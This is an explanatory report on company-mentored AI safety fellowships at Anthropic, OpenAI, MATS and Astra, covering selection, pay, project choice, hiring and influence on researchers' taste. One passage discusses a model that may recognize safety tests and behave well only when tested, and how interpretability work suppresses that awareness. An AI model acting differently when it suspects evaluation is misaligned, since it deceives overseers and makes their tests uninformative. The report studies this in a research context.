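# Company-Mentored Fellowships and Their Influence on Early-Career AI Safety Researchers

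## What company-mentored fellowships are and how they could shape a researcher

A company-mentored fellowship is a fixed-term, paid research placement in which staff of an AI developer supervise someone who is not a regular employee. Most placements last roughly three to six months and are in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies are mainly frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fellows are early in their safety careers, though not necessarily young. Anthropic announced its first program in December 2024 with mid-career technical people in mind, specifically those who wanted to change fields.

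Company-mentored fellowships come in two forms. In a company-run program, an AI developer funds and staffs the fellowship, as Anthropic does with the Anthropic Fellows Program and OpenAI with the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. In a company-mentored stream, a developer's employees mentor a group of fellows within an independent program. MATS, the best-known host of such streams, is a nonprofit that runs the largest independent AI safety research fellowship and matches fellows with mentors from companies, nonprofits, government and universities.

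The two forms can overlap. Ethan Perez and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams at Anthropic, are among the eleven mentors listed in MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for that company's stream. They are also potential mentors for a residency that Anthropic opened in autumn 2026. A newcomer can have the same supervisor either way, and the difference is who runs the program.

### How it differs from a grant, an internship or a job

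These fellowships differ from more familiar ways of supporting a junior researcher in who pays, who chooses the problem, who supervises, and who controls the next career step.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the problem | Who supervises | Who controls the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | A funder | The researcher | Nobody, unless the researcher finds someone | The researcher |
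| Internship | The company, as a temporary employer | The host team | The host team | Largely the company, through a return offer |
| Job | The company | The company | A manager | The job continues by default |
| Company-run program | The company, through a stipend | The fellow, within the company's priorities | Company staff | The fellow, with the company as referee and possible employer |
| Company-mentored stream | The independent program | The fellow, mostly from mentors' proposals | Company staff, alongside the program's own research managers | The fellow, with a possible extension from the program and the mentor as referee |

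A fellow is supervised much like an intern but has an employment status similar to a grantee's. Anthropic told applicants to its pilot that it would not officially employ fellows but expected them to spend 40 hours a week on their projects.

Researchers can have contact with company staff without the company choosing their research question. MATS also runs a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research agendas. Its advisors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, also have supervisors but work on a project "of their choice", according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). Programs like these are a natural comparison for testing whether company-mentored fellowships shape researchers mainly through the problems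 they offer.

### A short history

Anthropic's practice began informally, with about a dozen projects that its researchers completed with outside collaborators in the year before December 2024. Anthropic concluded that supporting technical people in their first attempts at safety research sped up work on its own safety priorities, whatever their previous experience. It then announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025, and aimed for each fellow to be first or co-first author of a paper.

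The pilot grew quickly, and Anthropic now says more than 200 people have participated since early 2025. It has also shortened the placement to four months. Fellows' projects have included Petri, a tool for auditing models, and work on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait.

OpenAI followed on April 6, 2026, when it announced a pilot fellowship running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Its first cohort is still at work, so almost all the evidence so far on how company-run programs affect people is about Anthropic's program.

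MATS is older than both, and had supported 446 fellows over four years when it published its call for applications, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's program was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, including Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

These fellowships have recently spread to other kinds of people and work. Anthropic's new residency is for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers. Its separate *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position is for philosophers, economists and lawyers, who spend four months testing and improving how well its model Claude reasons in their fields. Some of that is safety work only in a loose sense, since building training environments that make a model better at legal or economic reasoning also makes it more capable.

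Company-mentored fellowships are a small and very selective part of a much larger training system, so any influence they have on the field comes through relatively few researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations have published about hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That figure is one person's count from the spring, with no published method yet, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude. Even if all of Anthropic's 200-odd fellows had finished in 2026, they would make up only about a tenth of that year's graduates.

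### Where influence could enter

There are six plausible channels, and a fellow meets them in roughly the following order.

Admission to a fellowship changes the mix of people before any teaching begins. The mentors of a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream at MATS were looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. OpenAI says it is especially interested in empirically grounded work. Both preferences are reasonable, but they make a person whose strength is slow theoretical work less likely to apply and less likely to get in. Applicants may also build portfolios that they expect the mentors to like.

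Fellows then choose a research problem from the ideas that Anthropic's mentors pitch, and develop it together with the mentor. Anthropic says openly that these questions fit its overall research priorities. In its MATS stream, fellows have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Fellows there may also pitch their own ideas. Fellows have a real choice, but mostly from a list that someone else wrote, and a new researcher is badly placed to notice what the list leaves out.

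Supervision is usually weekly. In the joint stream, the primary mentor was also the main decision-maker on a project's key milestones. A fellow in that position hears every week which results an experienced person finds exciting, which look like noise, and when to drop a line of work.

Compute and model access also shape the work, though less visibly. Anthropic gives fellows about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI offers credits for its public interface and other resources, but no access to internal systems. Budgets like these make some experiments easy, such as running the same test thousands of times on many models, but they do little for a researcher who wants to spend four months thinking about a definition. A fellow with only the public interface can study what the company's model does but cannot examine its internals to see why.

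Fellows typically write a paper with their mentor, who is then the obvious person for their next employer to call, so they benefit from the co-authorship and the reference after the placement ends. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently receive funding and continued mentorship afterwards to finish their projects. For a researcher with no publication record in the field, having one well-known co-author can account for most of their reputation.

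The last channel is the prospect of a job. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to join the company full-time. This prospect can influence even fellows who never receive an offer. A fellow who hopes for one has a reason to choose the project the company values most and to adopt its way of talking about problems, without being asked.

### Research taste

Several of these channels affect research taste, which is a researcher's judgment about which questions are worth asking, which methods will work and which results matter. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), defines taste broadly in *My Research Process*, including every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding which odd result to spend another week on.

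A disagreement from late 2025 illustrates a difference in taste. Suppose a language model behaves perfectly in every safety test, and two researchers suspect that it has recognized the tests.

The first researcher thinks as Nanda does in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). She writes one prompt that announces a test and another that announces a real user. She records the model's internal activity on each and subtracts one from the other to find a direction that tracks the idea "this is a test". She then removes that direction while the model runs and repeats the safety tests. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by Nanda's account it seems to have worked, in that the model no longer appeared to think it was being tested and the tests became informative again. If this had failed, she would have tried something more elaborate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,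 in which the DeepMind team argues for pragmatic interpretability, calls this "method minimalism". After about two weeks of open exploration, she also wants to see a result on some objective task.

The second researcher shares the outlook of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team. He worries that because nobody knows why the subtraction works, nobody will know when it is about to stop working. For his next experiment, he trains a small model with very few internal connections instead of studying the large one. He finds the handful of parts that produce one simple behavior and sets everything else to its average value. If the behavior survives, those parts are enough to explain it. He learns nothing this month about whether the large model is gaming its tests, but he accepts that because he wants knowledge that will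 still hold for models quite different from today's.

Both approaches are reasonable, and each has produced results. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activity into readable pieces, and felt that it had learned little until it tried the technique on concrete tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than much simpler tools at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. The OpenAI essay reports explaining simple behaviors with about half a dozen small components, whereas a well-known 2022 analysis of a similarly complex behavior needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each 64 channels wide. The essay also says that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding.

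This difference in taste exists even within one company. Nanda's best example of the pragmatic style is Anthropic's work, and the OpenAI essay describes a different Anthropic project, on tracing circuits, as part of the ambitious program. What a fellow learns probably depends at least as much on the mentor as on the company, so a "company effect" on taste is hard to define and even harder to measure.

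Nanda thinks that research taste is largely learned, and compares learning it to training a neural network on examples. These examples are scarce, because an experiment can give feedback within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether the idea behind a project was any good. Nanda calls mentors "perhaps the biggest accelerator" because they supply ready-made answers, and advises junior researchers to predict what their mentor will say, study the cases where they guessed wrong, and absorb the mentor's way of reasoning. This is an experienced mentor's advice and not a measurement, but it describes how a fellowship could change someone's taste. It also implies that a four-month fellowship is long enough to correct a fellow's experimental habits many times, but hardly long enough to show whether the problem was worth choosing, so the fellow leaves with the mentor's opinion on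 that question and very little evidence of their own.

Mentorship is therefore meant to shape a fellow's taste to some extent, and nobody would object to a fellow learning to spot a flawed experiment. The worry is that companies will influence the slower, strategic part of taste, which determines which problems fellows think are important and which they never consider. When Anthropic opened its residency for senior people, it wrote that the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research. Yet even those residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined.

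### Selection and shaping

If former fellows favor the company's problems and take jobs there, this could reflect a selection effect (a difference that existed before the program because of who applied and who got in) or a shaping effect (a change the program caused). Selection is a serious rival explanation because the programs are so hard to enter. Many fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and cleverhack repeats a figure of about 1.6% for Anthropic's program, from more than 2,000 applications. A company that picks so few people from so many can pick those who already think as it does, and many of them presumably applied because they hoped to work there. Selection happens again inside the program, when fellows rank the projects and gravitate to mentors they already agree with. The best comparison would be with near-miss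 applicants, people whom a program narrowly rejected. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even good assessments predict later performance only moderately well, so chance probably decides many of the close calls. Applicants just below the line should therefore closely resemble those just above it.

### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is whether the programs change fellows' research taste, so that they choose different problems or next experiments than they would have without the fellowship. The second is whether the programs change careers, both by keeping people in safety research who would otherwise have left and by moving them toward the companies and away from universities, nonprofits and government. The third is whether the programs are mainly recruitment. A high hiring rate alone cannot answer this, because hiring fellows and influencing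 their taste can happen separately. A company could use a fellowship as a four-month job trial without changing anyone's taste, or hire almost none of its fellows and still send a few hundred people into the field who share its view of which problems matter.

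## What the companies' own documents say about their fellowships

Anthropic and OpenAI set out the terms of their fellowships in calls for applications and job postings. These documents are good evidence of what fellows get, since a company that advertises a stipend has to pay it, but weaker evidence of why a company runs a fellowship, because companies write them to attract applicants. Anthropic has rewritten its call several times in two years, though, and comparing the versions gives some idea of how its plans have changed.

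### From application to public output

In January 2026, Anthropic was recruiting safety fellows to start in May and July. Applicants went through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They had to be fluent in Python, available full-time for four months, and authorized to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees but not for fellows, which excludes many researchers in other countries even though the program is meant to widen the field.

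Applicants deal mainly with Constellation, a nonprofit that handles applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, California. Fellows can work there, in another shared workspace in London, or remotely, and mentors visit the workspaces. Anthropic's December 2024 call for the pilot said that such workspaces also host other AI safety researchers. Fellows can therefore pick up ideas about which problems matter from these researchers as well as from their mentors, which makes the company's influence harder to isolate.

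Anthropic then matches fellows with mentors and projects. An undated advertisement for a program lead, apparently from 2025, shows that staff propose the projects and choose among them before fellows see any. The lead would collect proposals from Anthropic's researchers, ask for feedback on them, coordinate the choice of the best ones, and match fellows to projects by skills and interests. The advertisement doesn't mention proposals from fellows, but Anthropic lets fellows pitch their own ideas in its MATS stream and may well do so here too.

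The areas on offer have barely changed since the pilot:

- Scalable oversight, which means keeping models helpful and honest even once they know more than the people supervising them.
- Adversarial robustness and AI control, which means keeping systems safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.
- Interpretability.
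- The possible welfare of AI systems.

The mentors have not changed much either. Nine of the fourteen potential mentors Anthropic named in the pilot call were also among the fifteen it named in January 2026. Neither list was complete, but a fairly small and stable group seems to have supplied many of the ideas. The research areas are broader than a purely commercial program would cover, since research on AI welfare has no obvious use in a product, but Anthropic wants an empirical project in every area.

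By autumn 2026, Anthropic was telling applicants that fellows "choose and shape" their projects with their mentors. That phrase could cover very different experiences. One fellow might get a one-sentence question from a mentor and spend the first month deciding how to approach it, while another might get a written plan, working code and a list of experiments to run. Anthropic does not publish how many pitches a fellow typically sees, how many fellows bring their own idea, or how often a project turns out differently from what the mentor expected, so readers cannot tell from its calls for applications how much freedom fellows have in practice.

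A fellow in the United States receives $3,850 for a 40-hour week, or roughly $67,000 over four months, plus benefits. Anthropic also pays for compute and other research expenses. Fellows mostly use open models, which anyone can download, and public APIs, which let outside developers send requests to a company's models.

This reliance on outside tools gives fellows some independence. Other researchers can repeat their experiments, and a fellow who leaves for a university can keep using much the same tools. It also makes the fellowship an incomplete job trial, because Anthropic learns how someone does research but less about how they would cope with its internal systems.

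Anthropic wants each project to end in something public, such as a paper. In January 2026 it told applicants that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A few months later, in a posting for a new reinforcement learning track, it gave the same figure for just one earlier cohort. By the autumn it was reporting that over 65% of all fellows had published work from their fellowship. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that fellows became less productive, because producing a paper is not the same as publishing one, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. But the changing description is a reason not to rely heavily on any of these percentages. The four-month deadline also favors questions that a few months of experiments can answer.

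### How the program changed after the pilot

Anthropic's pilot lasted six months. By the time the company advertised for a program lead, the placement had become roughly two months, with another four for fellows whose progress and performance earned an extension. In 2026 Anthropic changed it to four months, again with a possible extension. The two-month placement let the company decide early whom to keep, but it also gave fellows a strong reason to have something impressive by the eighth week, which makes a risky project much less attractive. The four-month placement probably eases this pressure somewhat.

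Fellows' pay rose from $2,100 a week in the pilot, an annual rate of about $109,000, to an annual rate of about $200,000 in 2026. The 2026 rate is close to the bottom of the $210,000 to $435,000 salary range Anthropic advertised for the program's lead. Joining the pilot could mean a serious pay cut for an experienced software engineer, and the current program is easier to afford.

Anthropic's research budget for each fellow has stayed at about $60,000 in total, though the monthly amount has risen. Anthropic allowed pilot fellows about $10,000 a month for six months to cover compute, human data and other research costs. It now allows about $15,000 a month for four months. If anything, having the same total to spend in less time favors people who run experiments quickly.

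The intended career stage has also shifted. Anthropic designed the pilot mainly for mid-career professionals but accepted applications from anyone. It now tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers. In September 2026, the careers office of the University of Southern California's engineering school promoted the program as an opportunity for "recent or soon-to-be graduates" (USC Viterbi, 2026). That description is the university's, not Anthropic's, but it shows that new graduates may now hear about the program. A new graduate is probably easier to influence than an engineer with fifteen years of experience, because the graduate has fewer research habits and fewer other supervisors to compare the mentor with.

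Anthropic also changed its description of a good fellow. In 2024 it wanted people who could "execute research projects independently while incorporating feedback on direction". By January 2026 it had dropped that line and was asking for people who could "implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". This is a limited change, since the pilot's selection criteria already included coding speed and clear communication. But Anthropic no longer explicitly asks for independence, which was the only quality on the earlier list that had to do with directing one's own work.

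### Tracks outside safety research

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was running the safety fellowship together with a second one in security. Anthropic wanted the security fellows to speed up the use of AI models to protect code and infrastructure. The two fellowships had the same pay, compute budget and length, but mostly different mentors. This security work is still fairly close to the program's original purpose.

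During the first half of the year, Anthropic announced that it was expanding the program "across teams at Anthropic", citing the success of the safety fellowship. The program now had five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By September, USC Viterbi was listing the economics and societal impacts track as a fellowship at the Anthropic Institute, with a focus on economics and policy.

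The reinforcement learning track is the clearest departure from safety. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behavior earns a good score, and an "environment" is a task together with its scoring. Among the possible projects that Anthropic lists for these fellows are:

- building environments that improve Claude at tasks in the fellow's own field of expertise
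- building tools that improve the quality of training data
- research on reinforcement learning algorithms
- building environments for safety-related tasks

Only the last of these is specifically about safety. The others are largely capabilities research, work meant to make AI models more powerful, although better training methods can also help with safety. None of the seven mentors Anthropic names for this track was on its January list for the safety fellowship.

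Anthropic says openly that it supports the fellows on "capabilities-focused projects", while Constellation supports those who work on safety and security. In mid-2026, all applicants used the same portal, but the company said it was working to separate the two kinds of application in future rounds.

The stated purpose changed along with the projects. Anthropic's aim for the safety track was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", while its aim for the newer reinforcement learning track was to "foster AI research and engineering talent". Safety applicants should be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Reinforcement learning applicants should want AI to be safe and beneficial for society, a goal almost everyone in the industry would say they share.

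Anthropic asks applicants which tracks they prefer but by default considers them for all five, so someone who applies to work on safety could receive an offer to work on training methods. Whether this happens often is unknown because the postings contain no numbers for each track, but one can no longer count every new Anthropic fellow as an addition to the safety field.

### Programs for senior people and scholars

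The Anthropic Residency, a new program for senior technical people, offers placements of six weeks, three months or six months, with pay at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Residents need no background in machine learning, and the program includes time for self-study.

Anthropic matches each resident to problems its researchers have outlined, based on the resident's interests and background, so residents do not seem to get more say than fellows, despite their seniority. This is understandable for a physicist who has never trained a model. Residents may take more control as they learn the field, but the call does not promise this.

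Residents also work closer to the company than fellows do. They use frontier models, and Anthropic prefers them to work from its San Francisco offices, although it allows remote placements. They may also be able to do capabilities research. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an automatically extracted summary of the British posting, lists safety, security, machine learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams that residents could join.

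One possible reason for the interest in senior people is that AI now does more of the work that junior staff used to do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Hiring managers were also putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise and implementation. The study covered employees, so it does not directly explain the Residency. However, Anthropic still selects ordinary fellows partly for implementing ideas quickly. If that skill is losing value inside the company, the fellowship may become a less reliable way into a job there, and fellows will depend more on having developed good research taste.

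The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship departs further from the original format. It will run from January 12 to May 8, 2027, and Anthropic will pay each fellow a total of $100,000 to $167,000, at least one and a half times the rate it pays safety fellows. Applicants need a doctorate in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or equivalent research experience, and should already use Claude in their daily work.

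Anthropic gives each of these fellows a "concrete, scoped project" matched to their background. A philosopher might write difficult cases that call for ethical judgment, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. Fellows then turn these into tests and training environments for Claude. They have access to frontier models and internal evaluation tools. An employer of record (a firm that formally employs staff on another company's behalf) hires them on a fixed-term contract.

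Anthropic's posting for this fellowship doesn't mention papers or any other public output, though public output has been central to its safety fellowship since the pilot. Some of these fellows may still publish. But a safety fellow who leaves with a paper can show it to any employer, while a legal scholar who spends four months building private training tasks has produced work that is mainly useful to Anthropic. As described, the position looks more like a short expert contract than a way into a research field.

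### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI's program is closer to Anthropic's original pilot than to Anthropic's newer offerings. OpenAI says the program supports "independent safety and alignment research" by people outside the company. The placement lasts just under five months, and OpenAI provides mentors, a monthly stipend and compute support. In return, it expects a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

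OpenAI's priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, methods that protect privacy, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. It invites applications from computer scientists, social scientists, and specialists in human-computer interaction. OpenAI's list overlaps with Anthropic's but has more room for questions about how people use AI systems and are affected by them. Unlike Anthropic's, it does not include interpretability or AI welfare, although OpenAI makes clear that the list is incomplete.

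OpenAI does not say in its announcement who proposes the projects. Anthropic tells applicants that mentors pitch ideas, while OpenAI says only that fellows will "work closely with OpenAI mentors". The word "independent" in the announcement suggests that fellows might bring their own questions, but OpenAI wrote it before choosing any fellows, and a mentor can steer a project regardless of who proposed it.

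Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which keeps them at a distance from the company, but the API credits make OpenAI's models the cheapest for them to study. Constellation is involved here too, providing workspace in Berkeley and answering applicants' questions. Fellows of the two companies can therefore work in the same building, which is one more reason to doubt that each company's fellows learn only that company's view of the field.

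| Program | Length | Pay at a yearly rate | Where the problem comes from | Models and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 pilot | 6 months | About $109,000 | Project ideas from mentors | Public APIs and open models only |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | About $200,000 | Mentors' pitches, which fellows choose and shape | Mainly public APIs and open models |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 | Anthropic researchers outline it | Frontier models |
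| Conceptual Reasoning fellowship | 4 months | $300,000 to $500,000 | A scoped project matched to the fellow | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | API credits, no internal access |

Anthropic's programs that offer better pay and closer access also define the problem more tightly. This may simply reflect what each group needs, because newcomers from other fields can hardly be expected to arrive with a machine learning project. Either way, the company has more influence over what people in its newer programs work on, at least at the start.

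### What the companies say about hiring

Anthropic has become more direct about wanting to hire its fellows. For the pilot, it looked for people who were excited about doing empirical safety research full-time, "including after the Fellowship", and did not specify where. It did not guarantee job offers, but said strong performance might show that a fellow would fit in at the company, and that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. By January 2026, it was looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". The reinforcement learning posting uses the same phrase, but describes the work fellows move into as "empirical AI research", without the word "safety".

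Anthropic lists interest in a job among the signs of a good fit, not among the requirements, and encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. Someone who intends to return to a university can still apply, but knowing what the company hopes for may lead them not to apply or not to mention their plans. Whether reviewers ask about this interest, and how much weight they give the answer, is not public.

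Even a mild preference of this kind adds to the selection effect, because people who already want to work at Anthropic will often accept an offer whether or not the fellowship influenced them. The high hiring rates Anthropic reports are therefore weaker evidence of influence than they look.

Anthropic wrote the advertisement for a program lead to recruit an employee, so it had less reason to reassure prospective fellows. In the advertisement, Anthropic credited its fellowship and similar programs with a majority of the Alignment Science team's recent papers and new hires. The lead's duties included working with the company's recruiters to place successful fellows in full-time roles at Anthropic and other safety organizations. Anthropic did have reason to make the program sound important to job applicants, and "similar programs" could include many others. Still, the advertisement is strong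 evidence that Anthropic relied on the fellowship for research and staff well before it mentioned an interest in hiring fellows in its call for applications.

Widening the field is another recurring aim in these documents. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it argued that AI safety needed "a broader pool of researchers", and it now says that it has supported many fellows to work full-time on safety elsewhere. The program's focus on published papers and tools that outsiders can use fits that aim well, since a company that only wanted to try out future employees would have less reason to design it that way. But papers on Anthropic's own priorities are valuable to Anthropic even if it hires nobody, so these features do not prove that the company is acting for the good of the field.

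The newer programs are mixed in this respect. Anthropic wants residents to be ready to continue in AI research "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", but it also warns them that most of its full-time research roles require moving to San Francisco, which only matters to someone considering a job there. In an earlier residency posting, Anthropic wanted candidates to be open to a full-time role if the placement suggested a good fit. The Conceptual Reasoning posting, by contrast, mentions a possible extension but not a permanent job.

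Anthropic openly states that recruitment is an aim of its main fellowship, but the documents do not establish that it is the primary aim. The same four months can give the company research it wants, a close look at a possible employee, and a larger pool of researchers to draw on later. OpenAI writes of developing "the next generation of talent" and does not mention jobs at OpenAI in its announcement. This is only weak evidence that its purpose is different, since the company could still make offers to fellows when the first cohort finishes in February.

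## How company staff supervise fellows inside independent training programs

Staff of AI developers also supervise fellows whom their company does not pay. This happens mostly at MATS, which has trained researchers since late 2021 and now has 631 alumni. In 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. Each cohort spends 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and is divided into streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda.

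Whether a nonprofit host weakens a company's influence on fellows depends on which parts of the fellowship the nonprofit provides.

### What the host provides and what the mentor provides

MATS provides almost everything a fellow needs except the research idea. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month for compute in technical tracks, and free housing, meals and travel. It also supports J-1 visas, so company staff can mentor fellows there whom their own company's program might have to turn away. The stipend is well under half of what Anthropic pays its own fellows, although free housing in Berkeley makes up some of the difference. The compute budget has caught up quickly. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for all 12 weeks, which is less than the new monthly limit for technical fellows.

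Each fellow also has a research manager, a MATS employee who checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. According to MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager*, these managers may give feedback on papers, join the research team in a supporting role, or make sure the project has a workable plan. MATS also lists career advice, productivity coaching and help with conference submissions among their tasks.

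The mentor provides the project, or at least a starting point for one, supervises it for an hour or more a week, and can later act as a referee. In a company-mentored stream, an employee of the developer does all of this. Research managers mainly provide support, though they could in principle offer a second opinion on whether a problem is worth studying, and MATS includes research strategy in the role. Built In's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, an advertisement for a similar job at another nonprofit, says more bluntly that candidates will not set research directions because "mentors and fellows own that".

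### A fellow's route through the megastream

In late 2025, mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI shared a stream at MATS that they called the "megastream". Of the 13 mentors MATS listed, 11 worked at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. Applicants submitted one application for all of them and could name the mentors they preferred.

Anthropic ran a pitch session at the start of the fellowship. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a nonprofit known for its work on AI control), and other safety organizations presented projects they wanted to supervise. Fellows could pitch projects too. They then had about a week to try some out. A fellow interested in whether a model hides its reasoning might spend two days on a crude version of the experiment, find no effect, and move on to another pitch.

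Fellows then submitted their preferences, and from the second week they worked on an assigned project, with the person who had pitched it as their primary mentor. They met their mentors and collaborators weekly, and some project teams also met daily without the mentors. Other supervisors could join as co-mentors. They were sometimes as involved as the primary mentor, but the primary mentor still had the main say on key milestones.

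This arrangement gave fellows more choice than its name suggests. MATS named Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood, as an example of someone who might pitch, so a fellow could enter through a company stream and end up with a nonprofit supervisor. Sorting fellows by stream to look for a company effect will therefore put some of them in the wrong group.

The trial week also gave fellows a chance to reject a project, but it probably favored projects that produce results quickly. MATS does not report how many fellows pitched their own ideas or who supervised those projects. Presumably a mentor had to like the idea enough to take it on, and a newcomer in their first week was competing with dozens of established researchers.

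A project that a fellow picked within the first two weeks could take up most of a year, because many fellows stayed on after the 12 weeks to finish their projects. MATS does not say who funded the extra time in this stream, but its own extension of 6 to 12 months is an obvious source. MATS estimates that about 75% of all its fellows continue into the extension, and that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

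### How the stream changed in 2026

By summer 2026, all 13 mentors MATS listed for the "Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream" worked at Anthropic. The stream had kept its name, but its two OpenAI mentors had left. Two new mentors, Scott Emmons and Milad Nasr, had previously worked at other frontier developers. Both had also had separate MATS streams, which dropped out before or during that summer's selection, according to MATS's analysis of its admissions (2026).

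In the autumn the stream's name became simply the "Anthropic Stream". The matching process stayed the same, but MATS no longer mentioned researchers from Redwood, OpenAI or other organizations presenting at the session.

This may only be a change in wording, and outsiders may still pitch ideas. If they don't, fellows went from choosing among several organizations' ideas to choosing among one company's, while the host, funding and research managers stayed the same. The range of ideas seems to have depended much more on whom the mentors' side invited than on the host's independence.

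### Mentors choose their fellows

Until 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the central review that the program introduced for the summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied, and MATS used language models to screen and score them. About 600 reached the last stage, where each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers from those rankings.

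At this stage the megastream used its own test, a five-hour research engineering exercise designed independently of MATS. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants completed it. The six who received offers averaged about 32, while the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test averaged about 22. MATS's own composite score had almost no correlation with the test results (0.05, confidence interval -0.17 to 0.26). This is weak evidence that the two measure different things, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection and therefore had similar composite scores. MATS narrowed the field, and the company side made the final choice by its own standard.

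Anthropic also considered some MATS applicants for its own fellowship, so the nonprofit's admissions process helped the company find candidates for a separate program.

For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS bases the final match on both applicants' and mentors' rankings, which adds to the selection effect.

### How many mentors work for frontier developers

MATS publishes biographies of its mentors but no count of them by employer. Its July 2025 list of 46 confirmed mentors for the following winter gave only names.

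At least 15 of MATS's approximately 100 mentors in summer 2026, or roughly one in seven, worked at AI companies. The megastream listed 13 Anthropic employees. Another Anthropic mentor, profiled in MATS's *Roger Grosse*, had his own stream, as did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The true number must be higher, since MATS also advertised mentors from OpenAI that summer and none of these 15 works there.

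The share of fellows with company mentors could be quite different, because some mentors take more fellows than others. The six megastream offers made up only about 5% of the summer cohort.

MATS has some control over this share. Its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) is a job posting for someone to recruit mentors, collect advisors' evaluations of them, and propose how to divide fellows among mentors and research agendas. This power to divide fellows is probably MATS's most important one over company influence, because it can decide how many fellows hear the projects Anthropic's staff pitch, even if it has little say in which projects those are.

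### Who pays

Philanthropists pay for nearly all of MATS. Its *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations totaling about $20.9 million for 2025. About $20.0 million of that came from the Good Ventures foundation and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. MATS lists no cash from an AI developer in 2024 or 2025. The developers' listed contributions are compute credits and product access: an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026, plus research grants of unstated value from Thinking Machines.

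Philanthropy subsidizes research that company staff choose and supervise. While raising money for 2026, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. At that rate, the six megastream fellows would have cost about $245,000, before any extension. Anthropic spends roughly $127,000 on the stipend and research budget of each fellow in its own program, so getting a full-time researcher in exchange for a mentor's time is a good deal for the company.

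The arrangement may be a good deal for the donors too. Experienced mentors' time is scarce, and the companies don't charge MATS for it. The results are usually public, and many fellows go on to work elsewhere.

How much the donors' money achieves depends on what would have happened without it. It funds research and training that would not otherwise have existed if the mentors would have supervised nobody from outside, but it mostly saves a rich company some money if Anthropic would have hosted the same people in its own fellowship. Anthropic's willingness to fund more than 200 fellows of its own suggests that at least some of the money is replacing what the company would have spent. The sums are small for a frontier developer. The subsidy matters more for the choice of research problems, because a stream where company staff propose most of the problems does little for a donor who wants to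 support questions that companies neglect.

### Astra and LASR Labs

Constellation also runs its own fellowship, Astra. Astra's mentors come from organizations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Astra Fellowship*, an announcement of its January 2026 cohort. Like MATS, Astra provides a stipend, compute and a weekly meeting with a research manager. It also has a team that helps fellows move into full-time jobs.

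| Program | Length | Pay per month | Compute per month | How fellows get a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
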